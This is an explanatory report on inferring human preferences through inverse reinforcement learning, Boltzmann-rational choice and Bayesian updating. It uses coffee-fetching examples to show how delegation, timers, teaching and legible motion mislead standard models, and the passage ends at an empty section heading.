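# Inferring human preferences when people delegate, set up routines or teach instead of acting directly

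## How preferences are inferred from behaviour

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what the person does. Economists have used it since the 1970s, largely to predict how people would respond to untried prices and policies. Computer scientists took up nearly the same problem in the late 1990s, because a machine acting for someone needs a description of that person's aims, and people find it hard to write one. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the two traditions, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe to be the largest application so far. It is a model of travellers' route preferences, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

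Nearly all of these methods assume that a person goes straight to what they want and takes it. But people often ask someone else, set a timer the night before, follow a habit, or do something slowly because a learner is watching. What an observer can learn from such behaviour depends on the assumptions of the standard methods, which are easiest to find in the formulas.

### One task, written out

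Suppose an office worker likes a coffee in the morning. Down the street is a crossing, with one café to the left and another to the right. A *state* is a situation the person can be in: at the desk, at the crossing, or in either café. An *action* is something the person can do in a state. At the desk, the person can stay or go out, and at the crossing they can turn left or right.

The *reward function* represents a person's preferences by giving each state or action a number for how much the person wants it. Suppose turning left into the first café is worth 2, turning right into the second café is worth 1, and everything else is worth 0, with the outing over once the person has a cup. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each state, such as "go out, then turn left". Policies can involve chance, as in "turn left nine times in ten". The discount factor $\gamma$, here 0.9, shrinks a reward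 for every step the person has to wait for it. The states, actions, reward function and discount factor, together with the facts about which action leads where, make up a Markov decision process.

Going out of the office pays nothing in itself. It is worth doing because of where it leads, and the *Q-value* of an action measures exactly that. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the person can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting in the best possible way ever after:

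$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the next state. At the crossing, left has a Q-value of 2 and right has 1, since the outing ends there. At the desk, going out has a Q-value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Staying for one more step and then going out has 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62. A person who maximises reward therefore gets up at once and turns left.

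### The inverse problem

This vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science that starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does the reverse. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as the problem of extracting a reward function "given observed, optimal behavior". The observer knows the states, the actions and where each action leads, watches what the person does, and looks for rewards that would make this behaviour the best available.

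Ng and Russell proved that a policy is optimal exactly when the rewards satisfy a set of linear inequalities. These require the chosen action in every state to have a Q-value at least as high as that of each alternative. Many reward functions satisfy all of these inequalities. If a person turns left every morning, for example, rewards of zero everywhere fit that behaviour because they make every action equally good. Doubling every reward also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as does adding the same amount to every state's reward in a task that never ends. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, regard scaling and shifting as harmless, like choosing to count in dollars or cents.

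Researchers worry more about cases where the recorded behaviour fits two reward functions that really differ. Someone who always turns left to the first café may find the second, on the right, almost as good, or may loathe it. Observing more mornings of the same kind will not settle this, but closing the first café for a week might, by showing whether the person turns right or goes without. Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can change the environment freely needs only a small number of such experiments to recover the reward function, apart from its units, provided that the person is not indifferent to everything.

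A less obvious ambiguity remains even with a complete record of the policy in one environment. If the reward for going out of the office rises by 4.5 and the reward for either turn at the crossing falls by 5, the person's behaviour stays the same in every state. Turning left is still worth 1 more than turning right, and going out is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (2 − 5) = 1.8, because the increase cancels the discounted later decrease. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with a proof that, for a standard model of noisy choice, reward changes that cancel in this way are essentially the only ambiguity left once the environment and the discount factor are fixed.

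Learning the altered rewards can do damage as soon as the environment changes. Suppose builders block the street, so that going out leads straight back to the desk. A robot acting on the altered rewards would go out again and again, collecting a reward of 4.5 each time. More generally, Rawat and Rust point out that reward functions that produce identical behaviour in the present environment can produce different behaviour once actions lead to new outcomes.

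Ng and Russell used rules to choose among the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour. They preferred functions under which the observed action is much better than the next best action, and functions with small rewards, most of them zero. The alternative is to keep every candidate and assign each a probability.

### Noisy choice and Bayesian updating

Probabilities need a model of how often people do something other than the best thing. The usual one entered IRL with Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), and Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still call it standard. It makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

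$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_R(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_R(s,a')\big)}$$

$R$ is a candidate reward function and $Q^*_R$ is the Q-value it implies. The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions open to the person and makes the probabilities add to one. Researchers call a person who chooses this way *Boltzmann-rational*, after the physicist whose distribution has the same form.

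The number $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. At $\beta = 0$ every exponential equals 1, so the person picks blindly among the options and an observer learns nothing from the choice. As $\beta$ grows, the better options take a larger share, and in the limit of infinite $\beta$ the person always takes the best one, which brings back the optimal behaviour of the original IRL problem. (Some authors divide by the parameter where others multiply. In Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, a study of teaching by demonstration, zero means perfect choice and infinity means blind choice.)

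For a given $\beta$, how much more often the person chooses one action than another depends only on the gap between the two actions' Q-values. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 1 makes the better action about 2.7 times as likely as the worse, and a gap of 3 makes it about 20 times as likely. The model therefore predicts that people make a mistake less often when it loses them more value. Behaviour depends on the rewards multiplied by $\beta$, so someone with rewards of 2 and 1 and $\beta = 1$ behaves exactly like someone with rewards of 4 and 2 and $\beta = 0.5$. If an observer is wrong only about $\beta$, which sets the amount of noise, the error is mild: they recover what *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls, for a closely related model, a "rescaled reward".

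*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the exponential formula from a person who settles for good enough. If we fix how far the person's choices fall below the best reward on average and assume nothing else about them, the result is the Boltzmann distribution, with a lower $\beta$ for a more easily satisfied person. Economists derive the same formula from a person who makes no mistakes but has passing reasons that the observer cannot see, such as a long queue or a wish for fresh air. If those reasons follow a certain bell-shaped distribution, the person's choices look Boltzmann-rational to the observer. The calculation for a single choice at the crossing is the same on both accounts, but the first treats a walk to the second café as a mistake and the second treats it as a sensible decision. Rawat and Rust observe that Bayesian IRL takes the first view and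 treats the randomness as error.

With a model of choice in hand, the observer can apply Bayes' rule. Start with a prior $P(R)$, the probability of each reward function before any behaviour comes in. Multiply it by the probability of each observed action under that reward function, then rescale so that everything sums to one:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_{t} P(a_t \mid s_t, R)$$

$D$ is the record of states and actions. The result, called the posterior, is the probability the observer now assigns to each reward function. Ng and Russell's tie-breaking rule is a special case. Ramachandran and Amir showed that, when the optimal policy is fully known, the rule selects the most probable reward function, given a prior under which most rewards are probably near zero.

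### Two cafés

In the crossing example, the observer might have two hypotheses. Under the first, the left café is worth 2 and the right café is worth 1. Under the second, these values are reversed. The observer has no idea which hypothesis is true, so each starts with a probability of 0.5. The rationality parameter is 1.

The person turns left. Under the first hypothesis the probability of that is

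$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1} \approx 0.73$$

and under the second it is $e^1/(e^1+e^2) \approx 0.27$. Because the prior was even, the posterior for the first hypothesis is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27), or about 0.73. One visit is decent evidence and no more, since a person with these tastes goes to the wrong café on more than a quarter of mornings.

Each further left turn multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by $e$, about 2.72. After three visits the odds are roughly 20 to 1 and the posterior is about 0.95. A right turn divides the odds by the same factor, so two lefts and a right give the same posterior as a single left. If $\beta$ were 3, one visit would be enough to reach 0.95, whereas if it were 0, the posterior would still be 0.5 after a thousand visits. An infinite $\beta$ makes the first visit conclusive, but if the person later visits the other café, the two visits together have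 probability zero under both hypotheses and the calculation breaks down. The model therefore needs some noise to handle inconsistent choices.

The observer can use the posterior to choose actions before it is certain of the person's preferences. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the one that is optimal for the probability-weighted average of the reward functions. After one visit, the café on the left has an average worth of 1.73 and the one on the right 1.27, so a robot fetching this person's coffee should turn left. Real problems involve far more than two hypotheses, and nobody can write the posterior down exactly, so Ramachandran and Amir drew samples from it. Bajgar and colleagues approximate it with a neural network, and their method can learn from the raw pixels of video games.

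### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that every act is a noisy attempt to collect reward in the task the observer is watching. Ramachandran and Amir state explicitly that their expert is "attempting to maximize the total accumulated reward" and is not, for instance, trying things out to learn about the environment. They also assume that the expert's policy stays fixed and does not depend on what happened earlier. This allows the observer to multiply the probabilities, so the three visits in the café example count as three separate decisions. Ho and colleagues point out that, as a further consequence, IRL normally treats people as doing a task and never as showing someone how to do it.

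Random noise can account for slips, but it is a poor model of systematic error. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites several results in which a wrong model of behaviour leads to a badly wrong reward function. An observer cannot simply learn the errors alongside the rewards, because behaviour alone does not determine both. The assumption can also fail when the person makes no error.

Suppose a person who wants coffee stays at the desk and asks a colleague who is going out to bring one back. The coffee arrives ten minutes later. An observer using the model above considers only two actions for the person at the desk, staying and going out, and records ten one-minute steps of staying. The observer compares the hypothesis that the person wants coffee, with the earlier rewards of 2 and 1, with the hypothesis that the person does not care for it and all the rewards are zero. With $\beta =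 1$, staying for one step has probability 0.46 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second. After ten steps, the observer's probability that the person wants coffee has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.28, even though the person asked for coffee and got it.

Adding "ask the colleague" to the list of actions is not enough to fix this, because the formula needs a Q-value for asking. Asking produces coffee only through the colleague, whose behaviour is not in the model. Jeon and colleagues encounter the same problem when a person gives instructions to a robot. The robot "cannot directly evaluate the reward of an utterance", they write, so it needs a separate rule that links the words to the behaviour they call for.

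## Direct, indirect and communicative action

A person who wants coffee can get it directly, by walking to the café, or indirectly, by asking a colleague to bring it. A *direct action* is valuable for its own effects on the world, within the task the observer is watching. An *indirect action* is valuable for what it leads another agent, a device or the person's later self to do. A *communicative action* is an indirect action that works by changing what an observer believes.

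A person who wants coffee can take any of these kinds of action. They can grind beans and pour hot water over them, or ask a colleague to bring a cup. They can fill a coffee machine in the evening and set its timer for seven the next morning. Or they can show a newcomer where the beans are, so that a pot is ready on mornings when the newcomer arrives first.

| Act | What comes between the act and the coffee | Kind | Result if nobody notices the act |
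|---|---|---|---|
| Making it | Only water and beans | Direct | Coffee |
| Asking for it | The colleague learns of the wish and fetches a cup | Communicative | No coffee |
| Setting a timer the night before | The machine switches itself on | Indirect, not communicative | Coffee |
| Showing a newcomer where the beans are | The newcomer learns where to look and later makes a pot | Communicative | No coffee |

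The words "within the task" mean that whether an act is direct depends partly on what the observer includes in the task. In the earlier example, leaving the office was worth doing only for what came a step later, but we can still call it direct because the crossing and the cafés belong to the task as the observer has modelled it. The value of setting the timer also depends on something later, but an observer who watches only the evening sees a person fiddle with a machine and go to bed with nothing to drink. If the observer extends the task to the next morning, setting the timer becomes an ordinary step in a plan. A request is communicative however much the model includes, because it works through the colleague's beliefs.

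### Would it matter if nobody saw?

A simple test is that an act is communicative if the person wouldn't have bothered with it had they known that nobody would notice. Noticing includes seeing or hearing the act, or finding its traces afterwards. It is safer to judge by the value the person expected than by the value the act turned out to have, because someone who calls out a coffee order to a kitchen that turns out to be empty has still made a request.

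A home-made cup and a timer both pass the test, so it does not separate direct from indirect action. We can separate them by supposing that everyone and everything outside the task carried on as though the act had never happened. The home-made cup would still be there, but the machine would not turn on at seven.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, build a related distinction into the mathematics of planning. Their *instrumental* planner has a model $W$ of how the environment responds to actions, and goals $G_I$ for that environment. The probability of a particular sequence of actions and consequences, $D$, is

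$$P(D \mid W, G_I) = \sum_{\pi} P(D \mid \pi, W)\,P(\pi \mid W, G_I)$$

Here $P(\pi \mid W, G_I)$ is the chance that the person adopts plan $\pi$, and $P(D \mid \pi, W)$ is the chance that the plan turns out as $D$. No observer appears in the formula, and a person who plans this way is oblivious to being watched. A *belief-directed* planner also has a model of an observer, $O_L$, and goals $G_B$ for what that observer should come to believe:

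$$P(D \mid W, O_L, G_I, G_B) = \sum_{\pi} P(D \mid \pi, W, O_L)\,P(\pi \mid W, O_L, G_I, G_B)$$

The observer $O_L$ applies Bayes' rule to the first formula, and so assumes that the person is an instrumental planner. The belief-directed planner predicts what this observer would conclude from each possible act, and values both that conclusion and the act's physical result.

An action can carry a message without any convention behind it because people can build on the goal it would ordinarily serve, much as speakers build on the literal meaning of words. Ho and colleagues give the example of a cyclist who lets go of the handlebars. A cyclist who does this on an empty road communicates nothing, but one who does it beside a friend is telling the friend that they can balance without hands.

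Belief-directed planning closely matches communicative action, but instrumental planning covers both the home-made cup and the timer, because a coffee machine is part of the environment $W$ and has no beliefs to change.

### Wasteful in one problem, best in another

Whether an act is optimal depends on the decision problem, which consists of some options, a model of what each leads to, and a reward function. Suppose a person who wants coffee can walk to the café or ask a colleague who is going anyway and remembers such requests nine times in ten. The coffee has a reward of 2, the walk there and back has a reward of −1, and the awkwardness of asking has a reward of −0.1. If the model omits the colleague, staying put is worth 0, going is worth 1 and asking is worth −0.1, so asking is the worst option. If the model includes the colleague, asking is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7 and becomes the best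 option, even though the person's preferences are the same.

Setting a timer takes a minute in the evening and seems to have no benefit unless we count its effect the next morning. Similarly, opening a cupboard, pointing at the beans and closing it again is pointless unless we count how it changes a newcomer's beliefs.

An action is a real mistake if it is still worse than some alternative after the observer has accounted for all of this. Setting the timer for seven in the evening is a mistake, but asking a colleague who then forgets is not, because the request was likely to work. Asking a colleague who has already gone home is a reasonable act based on a false belief. An observer can distinguish reliance on a helper from error by looking at what happens when the helper is away. Someone who relies on the colleague will stop asking during the colleague's holiday, while mistakes with the timer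 will continue regardless of who is in the office.

Without this check, an observer could make any behaviour look optimal by adding whatever they liked to the problem. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) reviews work on "resource rationality", which treats people as maximising expected utility subject to limits on thinking. On this view, some apparent biases are sensible ways to save effort. That may well be right in many cases, but adding a limit on thinking, like adding a colleague, should lead to a prediction that the observer can check.

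An observer who considers too narrow a range of goals cannot tell mistakes from deliberate acts that serve other goals. Ho and colleagues analyse an experiment by Butler and Markman in which an adult, while tidying up, touched a magnetic block to some paperclips, which stuck to it. For some children, the adult dropped the block and said "Oops!". For others, the adult placed it there deliberately without engaging the child, and for a third group the adult first told the child to watch. The children then got similar blocks that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds who had been told to watch explored the blocks more and tried more often to pick up paperclips. Butler and Markman detected no difference between the other two groups. The model of Ho and colleagues reproduces this pattern because neither the accident nor the unannounced placement helps with tidying, so an observer who considers only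 tidying treats both as noise.

### Predictable and legible motion

Roboticists have worked out in detail how the best movement changes when someone is watching. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two properties that people often confuse. *Predictable* motion is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, while *legible* motion lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare predictable motion to the usual, low-effort handwriting people use in a diary, and legible motion to the more careful handwriting they use when someone else has to read it.

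Their model assumes that the observer expects the mover to keep some cost low, such as the length of the path. A path $\xi$ with cost $C[\xi]$ has a probability proportional to $\exp(-C[\xi])$, much as in the Boltzmann model. Suppose the hand has travelled from its start $S$ to a point $Q$. If we count only the cheapest way of finishing the movement, the observer's probability for a goal $G$ is

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) \propto P(G)\,\exp\big(-C[\xi_{S \to Q}] - V_G(Q) + V_G(S)\big)$$

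where $V_G(X)$ is the lowest cost of getting from $X$ to $G$. A goal loses probability to the extent that passing through $Q$ is a detour on the way to it.

Suppose two mugs are 40 centimetres ahead of a person's hand, one 10 centimetres left of centre and the other 10 centimetres right, and each 10 centimetres of travel carries a penalty of 1. The person is reaching for the mug on the right. Halfway along a straight path, the hand is 5 centimetres right of centre, and the observer gives the correct mug a probability of 0.61. If the hand swings out to 15 centimetres right of centre, the probability at the same stage is 0.76. The swing makes the whole reach about 11 per cent longer, so the straight path is better unless somebody is watching, in which case the longer one may be better.

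To score a whole movement, researchers average the probability of the true goal $g^*$ over time:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(g^* \mid \xi_{0 \to t})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\,dt}$$

The weight $f(t)$ is larger early in the movement, so the measure gives higher scores to paths that reveal the goal sooner. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) still uses this measure, and *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) repeats the warning that exaggerated motion can raise legibility and lower predictability.

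Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction with 432 people, who watched a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reach for one of two nearby objects. Some rated how well the movement matched their expectations, and they scored the predictable path 0.8 points higher than the legible one on a seven-point scale. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and earned more points for faster correct answers. They averaged 6.75 with the legible path and 5.73 with the predictable one, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. Both differences fit the theory, but the type of path explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in each measure.

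HERB was an exception because people expected its legible path at least as much as its direct one. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach, and got five different answers. One thought its hand would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. Whether a path looks like a detour depends on which movements the observer thinks are efficient for the mover, and these observers disagreed about that.

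Legible motion can be worth its longer path when a person and a robot work together. Dragan, Bauman and Forlizzi (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, found that legible motion led to more fluent collaboration than predictable motion did.

The test of whether an act would be just as useful unseen can also apply to part of an act, as in legible motion. Grasping the mug is direct because it would be just as useful in an empty room, while the swing to the right is communicative because it would not.

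### Meaning, signalling and Habermas

An action is communicative, in the sense used here, if it works through what another person comes to believe. This is broader than the philosopher's notion of meaning something. Paul Grice, in *Meaning* (1957), rejected the view that an utterance has meaning because it tends to produce some attitude in an audience. On his own account, as Sacramento State's *Philosophy of Language* notes present it, the speaker must intend to produce a belief in the audience, and must also intend the audience to recognise this intention and treat it as a reason for the belief. A request for coffee meets both conditions. A person who leaves an empty cup where a colleague will see it, hoping that the colleague will think of coffee unprompted, meets only the first, but the act is still communicative here because it works through the colleague's beliefs.

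Grice's second condition does reflect part of how people interpret others. In *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, Bohn and Frank (2025) showed adults a cartoon animal between two tables. One table held a single toy, and the other held a toy of the same kind plus a different one. The animal turned to the table with two toys and asked for one of them with a made-up word. The sensible inference is that it wants the toy found only there, since it could have indicated the other kind more clearly by turning to the other table. People chose that toy about 80 per cent of the time, and did about as well when the animal only looked or pointed without speaking. In three further experiments, people chose it 74 to 80 per cent of the time when the animal acted intentionally, and 53 to 64 per cent of the time when it did not.

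*Signalling*, in the economic sense, is a special case of communicative action. A signal reveals a hidden trait of the sender, and others believe it because someone without the trait would find it too difficult or expensive to send. Ho and colleagues give driving a Maserati as an example of a costly signal of income. Showing a newcomer the beans doesn't depend on this mechanism, because the newcomer can see them. A signaller may also gain from a false belief, for instance by hiring a Maserati to appear rich, whereas someone who asks a colleague for coffee gains only if the colleague understands correctly.

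The philosopher Jürgen Habermas used the term "communicative action" differently from this report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he meant action aimed at mutual understanding. He contrasted it with instrumental and strategic action, which consist in choosing efficient means to an end. If someone exaggerates a headache to get a colleague to bring them coffee, Habermas would call that strategic action, but it is communicative under this report's definition.

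### Hard cases

Pressing a lift button is usefully classed as direct if the observer's model already includes the lift's response. A lift comes within a minute or so and does nothing surprising, so most models would treat "press the button, then ride up" as part of the task and pressing as direct. A literal definition, under which an action is indirect if its value comes from what a device then does, is less useful because it also makes switching on a lamp indirect. If the button rings a bell for a human attendant, the same press is communicative.

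Tidying before guests arrive can have both a practical purpose and the purpose of influencing what the guests think. Clearing the chairs lets people sit down, so it would be worth doing even if the guests noticed nothing. Hiding the laundry may serve only to make the host look orderly. To separate the two purposes, we can ask whether the host would still tidy for guests who came but paid no attention to the room. Asking whether the host would tidy if the guests cancelled would be misleading, because then nobody would need a chair either. Hosts also often hope that nobody will think about the tidying at all, so even the tidying meant to influence beliefs may fail Grice's second condition.

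A parent who cooks while teaching a child wants both to make dinner and to help the child learn. Ho and colleagues describe a father who has the same two kinds of goal when he ties his daughter's shoes, and their second formula allows for this because it includes both $G_I$ and $G_B$. Chopping an onion for dinner is direct action, but the parent may also chop slowly and tilt the knife towards the child, which is communicative. An observer who ignored the child would wrongly conclude that the parent is clumsy or likes chopping.

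Communicative action also includes deception, so knowing that an act is communicative does not establish that its message is true. An employee who types busily whenever the manager walks past is acting communicatively, since the typing would be pointless if nobody noticed, but the belief it produces is false. Grice would not count the typing as meaning anything, because the plan fails if the manager recognises the intention behind it. An observer who takes the typing for direct action will wrongly infer that the employee enjoys the work, and one who takes it for honest teaching will also be misled.

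### How people spot a communicative act

An observer has to notice that an act is communicative before interpreting it as one. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, proposed that to identify communication, people look for movements that quickly rule out any goal in the physical world. Such movements are rare when people are handling objects or going somewhere. An easy way to produce one is to repeat a movement that changes nothing.

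Their first study showed 30 Americans a white dot moving on a green background. The dot stood for an anthropologist on an island, who was either doing tasks or communicating with a helicopter overhead. Participants rated 23 paths from 1 (definitely not communicating) to 7 (definitely communicating). The researchers measured the rarity of a path as $1 - d^*/d$, where $d$ is the distance travelled and $d^*$ is the shortest distance between its two ends. A straight walk scores 0, a path twice as long as necessary scores 0.5, and a path that returns to its start scores 1. Rarity correlated with the ratings at 0.80, and at 0.87 in a repeat of the study with 30 new participants. In a separate study, ratings rose with each repetition of a path even though the total distance stayed the same.

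The effect depended on the decision problem, not just the shape of the movement. When the researchers kept the same path but drew lakes close along both sides, giving the anthropologist a reason to wind about, the average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99. Another group, who heard nothing about communication, had to think of a reason for each path, and did not find this significantly harder for the rare paths. So the raters probably favoured the communicative reading, rather than choosing it because they could think of no other.

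The ratings also depended on how quickly a path showed that it led nowhere. A model that compared each path with all the physical destinations it might lead to had a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings. It underrated paths that quickly showed they led nowhere by doubling back on themselves, and overrated paths that meandered in one direction and looked purposeful for a while.

The later studies used videos of a woman who stopped stirring a bowl to make a hand movement, such as wiping her hands. In some versions she made the movement where it could achieve nothing, in others she repeated it three times, and in others she did both. Participants had to say which of two videos showed communication, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. They were people in the United States, people in the Bolivian town of San Borja, and Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon.

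| Group | Chose the displaced movement over the ordinary one | Chose the repeated movement over the ordinary one |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 84% | 91% |
| San Borja | 61% | 76% |
| Tsimane' | 56% | 63% |

The Tsimane' figures, from the larger of two samples, are only a little above chance, and Royka and colleagues warn that the groups may have understood the task differently. A less direct question, whether someone else was in the room, gave clearer results. When the movement was both displaced and repeated, participants said yes in 95 per cent of American trials and 79 per cent of Tsimane' trials. For ordinary movements, both groups mostly answered that the woman was alone. This question is better evidence because it doesn't mention communication, although the researchers excluded 26 Tsimane' participants who gave the same answer every time.

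Later work suggests that whether a movement looks communicative depends on more than the absence of a physical goal. Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating through Acting*, filmed an actress making 30 everyday movements, each with the relevant object in her hand, on the table within reach, or missing. Her movements were identical in all three versions. Viewers rated the versions with no object the least communicative, at an average of 3.87 out of 7, against 4.23 with the object in use and 5.29 with the object nearby but untouched. The versions with no object should have been rated highest if only a lack of physical purpose mattered. Viewers identified the intended action 98 per cent of the time with the object in her hand, 85 per cent with it nearby and 42 per cent with it missing. Someone who mimes drinking beside a full cup makes it obvious both what the action would be and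 that they are not doing it.

People can also exploit this way of spotting communication. Royka and colleagues cite ethnographic reports of people who disguise an obscene gesture by scratching an eye with the middle finger, so that they can deny having meant anything. The employee who types so that the manager will see relies on the same deniability, because someone with a report to write would type too.

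## Delegation: what a request reveals

People hand a task over when someone else can do it with less effort or more skill, or when they have no time to do it themselves. A person in a meeting may ask for coffee because they don't want it enough to leave the room, and a person who makes bitter coffee may ask because a colleague makes it better. But anyone who asks has to find the helper, explain what they want, and trust the helper not to forget or misunderstand. An observer who knows roughly how much time, effort and risk each option involves can infer from a request how much the person wants the thing.

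### The value of a cup

Suppose a cup of coffee is worth $v$ units of effort to the person. Making it takes 4 units and asking a colleague takes 1. The colleague brings the coffee 80 per cent of the time, and when the colleague forgets, it is too late for the person to make it.

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Go without | $0$ |
| Make it | $v - 4$ |
| Ask the colleague | $0.8v - 1$ |

Asking is better than going without when $v$ is above 1.25, and better than making the coffee when $0.8v - 1 > v - 4$, which means $v$ is below 15. A request therefore puts both a lower and an upper bound on $v$. The upper bound arises because asking carries a one-in-five chance of not getting the coffee, an average loss of $0.2v$. When $v$ is above 15, that loss is more than the 3 units of effort that asking saves, so someone who wants coffee that badly will make it themselves.

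An observer who records only physical work sees that the person does not make coffee and concludes that $v$ is below 4. If the coffee is worth 10, this estimate is less than half the true value. The observer also misses the lower bound on $v$. A value below 4 could mean that the person dislikes coffee, which is unlikely given that they asked for it.

The upper bound holds only if the person can't make the coffee themselves after the colleague forgets. If they can, asking is worth $0.8v + 0.2(v - 4) - 1$, or $v - 1.8$, to anyone with $v$ above 4. This always beats the $v - 4$ they would get from making it without asking, so the upper bound disappears and everyone with $v$ above 1.25 asks. The useful evidence is then what the person does after a failure, because someone who makes the coffee must value it at more than 4.

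If the person is Boltzmann-rational, the probability of asking changes gradually around each bound. With $\beta = 1$, someone with $v = 8$ asks 80 per cent of the time, and someone with $v = 0$ or $v = 20$ asks 27 per cent of the time. The probability changes more slowly around the upper bound, where each extra unit of $v$ changes the gap between making coffee and asking for it by only 0.2. Around the lower bound, each unit changes the gap between asking and going without by 0.8.

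### Belief and control

The calculation took for granted that the observer knows how reliable the person thinks the colleague is, and that the person doesn't mind who makes the coffee. Let $p$ be the person's own estimate of the chance that the colleague delivers, and let $k$ be whatever extra value they get from doing the job themselves. Asking beats going without when $pv > 1$, and it beats making the coffee when

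$$(1 - p)\,v + k < 3$$

A request tells the observer that both inequalities probably hold, which is not enough to determine three unknowns. The effect of $p$ alone is large. With $k = 0$, the request means the following:

| Person's estimate that the colleague will deliver | Values of $v$ at which the person asks |
|---|---|
| 25% | None |
| 50% | 2 to 6 |
| 80% | 1.25 to 15 |
| 95% | 1.05 to 60 |

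Whether someone delegates depends on their own estimate of the colleague's reliability, even if it is wrong. If the coffee is worth 12 and the person wrongly thinks that the colleague delivers only 60 per cent of the time, they will make it themselves. An observer who knows the true figure is 80 per cent will conclude that the coffee is worth more than 15, mistaking distrust of the colleague for a stronger desire for coffee.

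The taste for control, $k$, is harder to observe, but economists have measured it. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) asked participants how hard an agent would have to work before they would hand over a decision. Each answer defined two gambles that the participant considered equally good, one from keeping the decision and one from delegating it. Participants later priced the same gambles with no decision right attached. On average they valued the delegation gamble about 17 per cent more, so they had been giving up roughly that much to keep control.

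If the same premium applied to making coffee, the upper bound in the example would fall from 15 to about 10. Money gambles in a laboratory are very different from making coffee in an office, so the figure only shows that an effect of this size can matter. Ferreira, in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, tested desires for independence from others, power and self-reliance as possible reasons for the premium, in France and Japan. Only self-reliance had a significant effect, and it did in both countries. A person who wants to be self-reliant may be as reluctant to hand a task to a machine as to a colleague.

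People may instead prefer to move as little as possible and leave more of the work to a helper, as Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) note in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*. In the example, this taste makes $k$ negative, and a $k$ of −1 raises the upper bound to 20.

An observer could separate distrust from a taste for control by offering the person a helper that they know never fails. Then $p = 1$, the term with $v$ vanishes, and a person who still makes the coffee must have a $k$ above 3. Varying the stakes is a weaker test, because people might keep the more valuable tasks for themselves either out of distrust or because their taste for control grows with the value of the task, for example as a percentage of it.

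### Reading words and actions together

Someone who asks for a blue key also reveals something about their goal, beyond wanting help. Since a robot cannot calculate the reward of an utterance directly, Ying and colleagues treat the person and the helper as one team with one plan. They treat a request as a report of part of that plan, so its probability under each possible goal depends on how well it fits the plan for that goal.

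For a goal $g$ with plan $\pi_g$, a request $u$, and actions $a_1$ by the person and $a_2$ by the helper, the inference step is

$$P(g \mid u, a_1, a_2) \propto P(g)\,P(u \mid \pi_g)\prod_{\tau} P(a_{1,\tau} \mid \pi_g)\,P(a_{2,\tau} \mid \pi_g)$$

This is the earlier Bayesian calculation with one new factor, $P(u \mid \pi_g)$. To compute it, the program finds the most efficient plan for the goal and picks out the steps worth mentioning to the helper, such as unlocking a door. It then uses a language model, an early version of GPT-3, to estimate how likely a person is to describe those steps in these words.

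The test was a maze game in which a human player wanted one of four coloured gems. Locked doors blocked some routes, each door needed a key of its own colour, and a robot could fetch keys and open doors but not pick up gems. In one maze, the player could walk straight to the green gem but asked the robot to unlock the blue door. The request nearly ruled out the green gem, because the player needed no help to reach it. It also counted against the red gem, which was closer to a red door. From the opening position alone, an observer would have had no reason to favour any gem.

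Ying and colleagues showed 20 such episodes to 120 people, half of whom saw the instructions. At the start, people who had read the instruction gave the true goal an average probability of 0.51. Those who had not gave it 0.23, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four gems. By the end, the averages were 0.94 and 0.92, so the instructions mainly helped people infer the goal earlier than they could from the actions alone. The model's probabilities correlated with people's at 0.965 when both had the instructions, and at 0.87 when people had them but the model ignored them.

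The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, so the results show that the model interprets sensible requests much as people do, but not whether people make such requests. The model also doesn't account for distrust. It assumes that a person whose plan needs the robot will speak up 95 per cent of the time, so someone who keeps quiet because they expect the robot to drop the key looks like someone who can reach their gem without help. Ying and colleagues also found informally that the inference could go wrong when the person stood still for a few extra turns, much as it did for the office worker waiting at the desk.

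### From inference to help

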